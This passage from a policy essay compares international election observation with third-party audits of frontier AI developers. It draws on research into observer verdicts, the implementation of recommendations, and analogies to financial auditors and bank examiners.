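- Outsiders must be unsure whether the government is honest. Observers would not have changed anyone's mind about North Korea or, for many years, Canada.
- A good verdict must bring rewards that outweigh the cost and risk of inviting observers. If donors in the example paid only 30 units for one, the cheat would expect to lose a unit and would stop inviting them.
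- Cheats must find a good verdict harder to get than honest governments do, but not impossible.

The second condition matters most. Egypt was able to refuse observers in 2005 because the United States supported it for strategic reasons. Hyde expects governments that cheat to be the first to stop inviting observers if powerful states lose interest in democracy. This prediction may soon be tested, since the US State Department told its diplomats in July 2025 to avoid commenting on the fairness of most foreign elections.

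Kelley gives more credit to campaigners who promoted observation. Hyde replies that there was little campaigning in the early years and that the observers themselves were reluctant. The UN turned down many invitations between the 1950s and 1990 because it thought monitoring violated national sovereignty.

### What was a good verdict worth to Madagascar?

Andry Rajoelina took power in Madagascar in March 2009 with the army's support. The African Union and SADC suspended the country, the EU froze most development aid, and the United States withdrew trade preferences. Mediators spent years arranging an election, which took place in two rounds in October and December 2013.

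Observers from the EU, the African Union and SADC judged Madagascar's election broadly credible, although the losing candidate alleged fraud. The winner, Hery Rajaonarimampianina, took office in late January 2014. The African Union readmitted the country within days, the EU resumed full cooperation in May, and the United States restored trade preferences in June.

The observers' findings were only one reason Madagascar was readmitted. Foreign governments also wanted the crisis to end, and both Rajoelina and the president he had overthrown stayed off the ballot. But a damning report would have made readmission much harder. Hyde notes that Western donors often required an internationally endorsed election before restoring normal relations after a coup.

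A reward this large also puts pressure on the observers. If their own governments are eager to lift sanctions, a mission that finds serious fraud will disappoint those governments as well as the host. And once the host has its reward, foreign governments have less influence over whether it fixes the problems identified in the final report.

### Do monitored elections improve?

Between 1980 and 2004, elections in multiparty countries that were not yet established democracies were 10 to 20 per cent more likely to be seen as representative if monitors attended, according to Kelley in *Election Monitoring*. Incumbents also lost power more often when monitors were present.

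Monitors may not have caused either difference. A government that plans an honest election has less to fear from inviting them, so monitored elections could look better even if the monitors achieved nothing. Missions also tend to skip countries where they expect few problems, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Kelley adjusted for factors that affect where monitors go, which makes it more likely that the monitors helped, but she doesn't claim to have proved it.

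Monitors often fail to prevent cheating. Politicians cheated in obvious ways in nearly 17 per cent of monitored elections, and another 24 per cent had serious problems that monitors did not directly call fraud. Kelley told Duke Today (2012) that about half the countries that had hosted monitors improved somewhat, though often only briefly. Monitoring worked best where a country was already changing, its people wanted reform and foreign governments were willing to use their influence.

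Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino, by contrast, find that monitoring makes a change of government more likely in dictatorships but has no effect in democracies. Both results could be true, because a dictator can lose an election without the country's institutions improving. But together they make it hard to predict where a mission will do the most good.

A mission's reputation can also affect an election before anyone votes. Opposition parties often have to decide whether to boycott an election they expect to be unfair. Kelley (2011) compared similar elections with and without observers and found that only reputable observers discouraged boycotts.

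### Whom do verdicts persuade?

Sarah Sunn Bush and Lauren Prather studied how voters react to observers by running survey experiments around elections in Tunisia, Georgia and the United States between 2014 and 2020. Some participants read that observers were present, or that observers had praised or criticised the election. The researchers then asked participants whether they trusted the result.

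According to *Roundtable Review 16-30* (Weeks, Daxecker and colleagues, 2025), hearing that observers were present made little difference overall to people's trust in an election, although observers with a good reputation raised trust in Tunisia and in the American election of 2016. Criticism from observers lowered trust mainly among the loser's voters, while the winner's supporters didn't change their minds. In Georgia, even praise seemed to reduce trust, perhaps because some people resented foreign involvement.

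The researchers could randomly assign what people read but not which party they supported, so something else about the losing party's supporters might explain their reaction. The experiments also showed people the observers' verdict directly, which rarely happens in real life. Few Americans know that international observers attend their elections. Daxecker suggests that much of what voters learn about observers' findings comes from opposition parties.

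If people react to AI audits the same way, a clean report will do little to reassure anyone who already distrusts AI companies, while a critical one may confirm their suspicions. Evaluators also have no opposition party to spread their findings. They will probably have more influence through the relatively few people who buy AI, insure it or make laws about it than through the public.

### How many recommendations do governments carry out?

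About half of the EU missions' recommendations have no effect. In a chapter of *The Future of European Electoral Support*, Domenico Tuccinardi reviewed 830 recommendations from 30 missions and found that half were not even discussed after the election. In another chapter, Xabier Meilán cites research showing that governments had not implemented 61 per cent of the recommendations that required a change in the law.

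An independent evaluation published by the OSCE (2026) similarly found that governments had implemented ODIHR's recommendations to a moderate extent. They accepted technical changes, such as retraining polling staff, more readily than legal or political ones, which can require them to give up control of state television.

Countries vary widely in how far they follow observers' recommendations. In Albania, ODIHR checked recommendations from the 2019, 2021 and 2023 elections and found that the authorities had fully implemented 11, mostly implemented 8, partially implemented 23 and not yet implemented the rest. After Serbia's 2022 election, CRTA, a local observer group, could assess 15 of ODIHR's 26 recommendations. It found that the authorities had fully implemented none of those 15 (*No progress in implementation of the OSCE/ODIHR recommendations*).

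These counts are an imperfect measure of influence. Some governments would have made the changes anyway, and Kelley acknowledges that many reforms recommended by monitors also had supporters at home. EU follow-up missions arrive after two or three years, and laws can take longer than that to pass, so a reform that is missing at that point may still be adopted later.

Tuccinardi doubts that better-written recommendations would help much. He blames the EU's member states, whose commitment to long-term reform is inconsistent, and notes that the EU cannot normally make aid depend on its recommendations. Governments that want aid or recognition therefore have a much stronger reason to seek a good verdict on election day than to read the final report.

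### Do AI companies act on outside findings?

The best evidence so far comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

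The researchers then picked out 211 findings that reflected badly on an identifiable model or developer and that, by the developers' own safety frameworks, might point to a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

A company's response to a finding counted only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. No such response was found for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

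Companies may have ignored fewer than 86 per cent of the problems, because a developer that fixed a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as having given no response. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 problems counted this way, the true response rate would be 57 per cent instead of 14. Companies may also have replaced some models before they had time to respond.

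But nobody outside the companies can tell which of those figures is more accurate. ODIHR settles such questions on its next visit, whereas AI evaluators rarely have a right to return. Even without the developer's help, an evaluator could still repeat its original test on a released model and publish whether the problem was still there.

### Is refusing an evaluator a bad signal?

AI developers are starting to come under pressure to admit embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter cites public calls for such evaluators by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Once several rivals have made such a call, any developer that keeps evaluators out will have to explain why.

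Hyde's first condition clearly holds, because outsiders are unsure which developers are careful. The other two hold much less well, because no large reward yet depends on a good audit, and a careless developer can improve its chances of a good audit by choosing a lenient auditor or redacting the worst evidence. In the earlier example, if a cheating government's chance of a good verdict rose from 30 to 90 per cent, it could expect 80 units, compared with 90 for an honest government, and donors would learn very little from the verdict.

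Governments also needed the observers' endorsement, whereas developers currently get credit just for giving evaluators access. Several groups could change that by making something developers value depend on the evaluators' findings.

**Customers** could refuse to buy from developers that haven't had a recent audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements in their purchasing rules, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. A hospital has more reason to care whether a model gives dangerous advice than what the developer does with unreleased models, so customers would probably reward audits of products more than audits of companies.

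Insurers could charge more for cover, or refuse it, if an audit went badly. Some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide these requests quickly, and to require developers with government contracts to have explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer that writes such a policy risks its own money, so it will want to see the evidence. Insurance would work best for harms that are fairly common and affordable, since no insurer could pay for a worldwide catastrophe.

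Investors could make funding conditional on behaviour audits, as they do with audits of financial accounts. But an investor can lose only what it put in, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a serious accident. Some investors may prefer a developer that takes more risks and releases models sooner.

Regulators can act even when doing so costs a developer business. California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, lets the attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. An evaluator's finding that a developer had broken its own framework could be useful evidence in such a case, though the fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance around the world.

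Developers might also discipline one another. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea follows a July essay in which Hassabis proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. That authority can fine firms and expel them from the industry, and it answers to a government regulator. An AI body without those powers would be closer to a voluntary association.

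### Two models with more force

Financial auditors and bank examiners do not depend on a host's wish to look good.

| | Election observers | Financial auditors | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the host lets them in | It wants a good verdict | The law requires listed companies to have audited accounts | The law gives them access |
| After a bad finding | Donors, courts and voters decide what to do | Investors and lenders may leave; lawsuits may follow | They can order changes, impose fines or remove managers |
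| What the public sees | A detailed report with recommendations | The accounts and a short opinion | Formal orders, but not examination reports or ratings |
| Who pays | Mostly governments and donors | The company | Often the banks, through compulsory charges |
| A notable failure | Kenya, 2017 | Enron, Wirecard | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |

### What does a financial audit add?

A listed company cannot skip its audit after a bad year. Its auditor must follow published standards, and investors can sue if the auditor's negligence costs them money. The missions that praised Kenya's election too early lost some of their reputation, but an accounting firm in a comparable position could also lose a lot of money.

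Financial auditors also choose from a few standard conclusions, one of which is that the company did not provide enough evidence for them to give an opinion. Lenders and investors immediately understand how serious that is. An AI evaluator can report that most of its evidence was redacted, but no one is obliged to react.

These advantages did not prevent Enron's fraud. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The United States responded in 2002 by restricting such work and creating a board to inspect and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

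Eighteen years after that reform, the German payments company Wirecard collapsed when it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Journalists at the *Financial Times* had raised doubts about the company for years, partly with help from insiders. Election observers routinely seek out people with complaints and publish much of what they learn, while financial auditors work mainly from a company's records and usually publish only their conclusions.

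Liability would also be harder to apply to AI evaluators than to accountants, because a court can compare an accountant's work with detailed standards and AI evaluation has no agreed equivalent. A small nonprofit could not survive a large lawsuit, so it might avoid difficult questions or hedge its conclusions until they were useless. It would make more sense to hold evaluators liable for hiding conflicts of interest or misreporting their results than for failing to predict what a model would do.

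### What can a bank examiner do?

Amodei cites the supervisors inside large banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. These supervisors don't need an invitation, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot end their access. If they find a serious problem, they can order the bank to fix it, and the authorities can ultimately close the bank.

The public sees little of this work. American banks are not even allowed to disclose the ratings that examiners give them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen important weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. Most customers learned about the warnings only after the collapse.

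Bank examiners have a good reason to keep their findings secret. If they announced that a bank looked weak, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent. AI developers face no exact equivalent of a bank run. Reporting that a developer monitors its models badly does not usually make the monitoring worse, although explaining how to defeat a safeguard can do harm. AI examiners could therefore publish much more than bank examiners do.

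METR's access to Anthropic is similar to a bank supervisor's access to a bank, but Anthropic can end that access and redact METR's report. Anthropic couldn't end a government examiner's access, but the public might learn even less if the examiner kept its findings confidential, as bank supervisors do.

Officials can also use their powers to protect a company. In 2019, Germany's financial regulator responded to the *Financial Times* articles about Wirecard by filing a criminal complaint against the journalists who wrote them. An AI regulator that saw a developer as a national champion could make the same mistake, and an outside evaluator with the right to publish would be one of the few people able to correct it.
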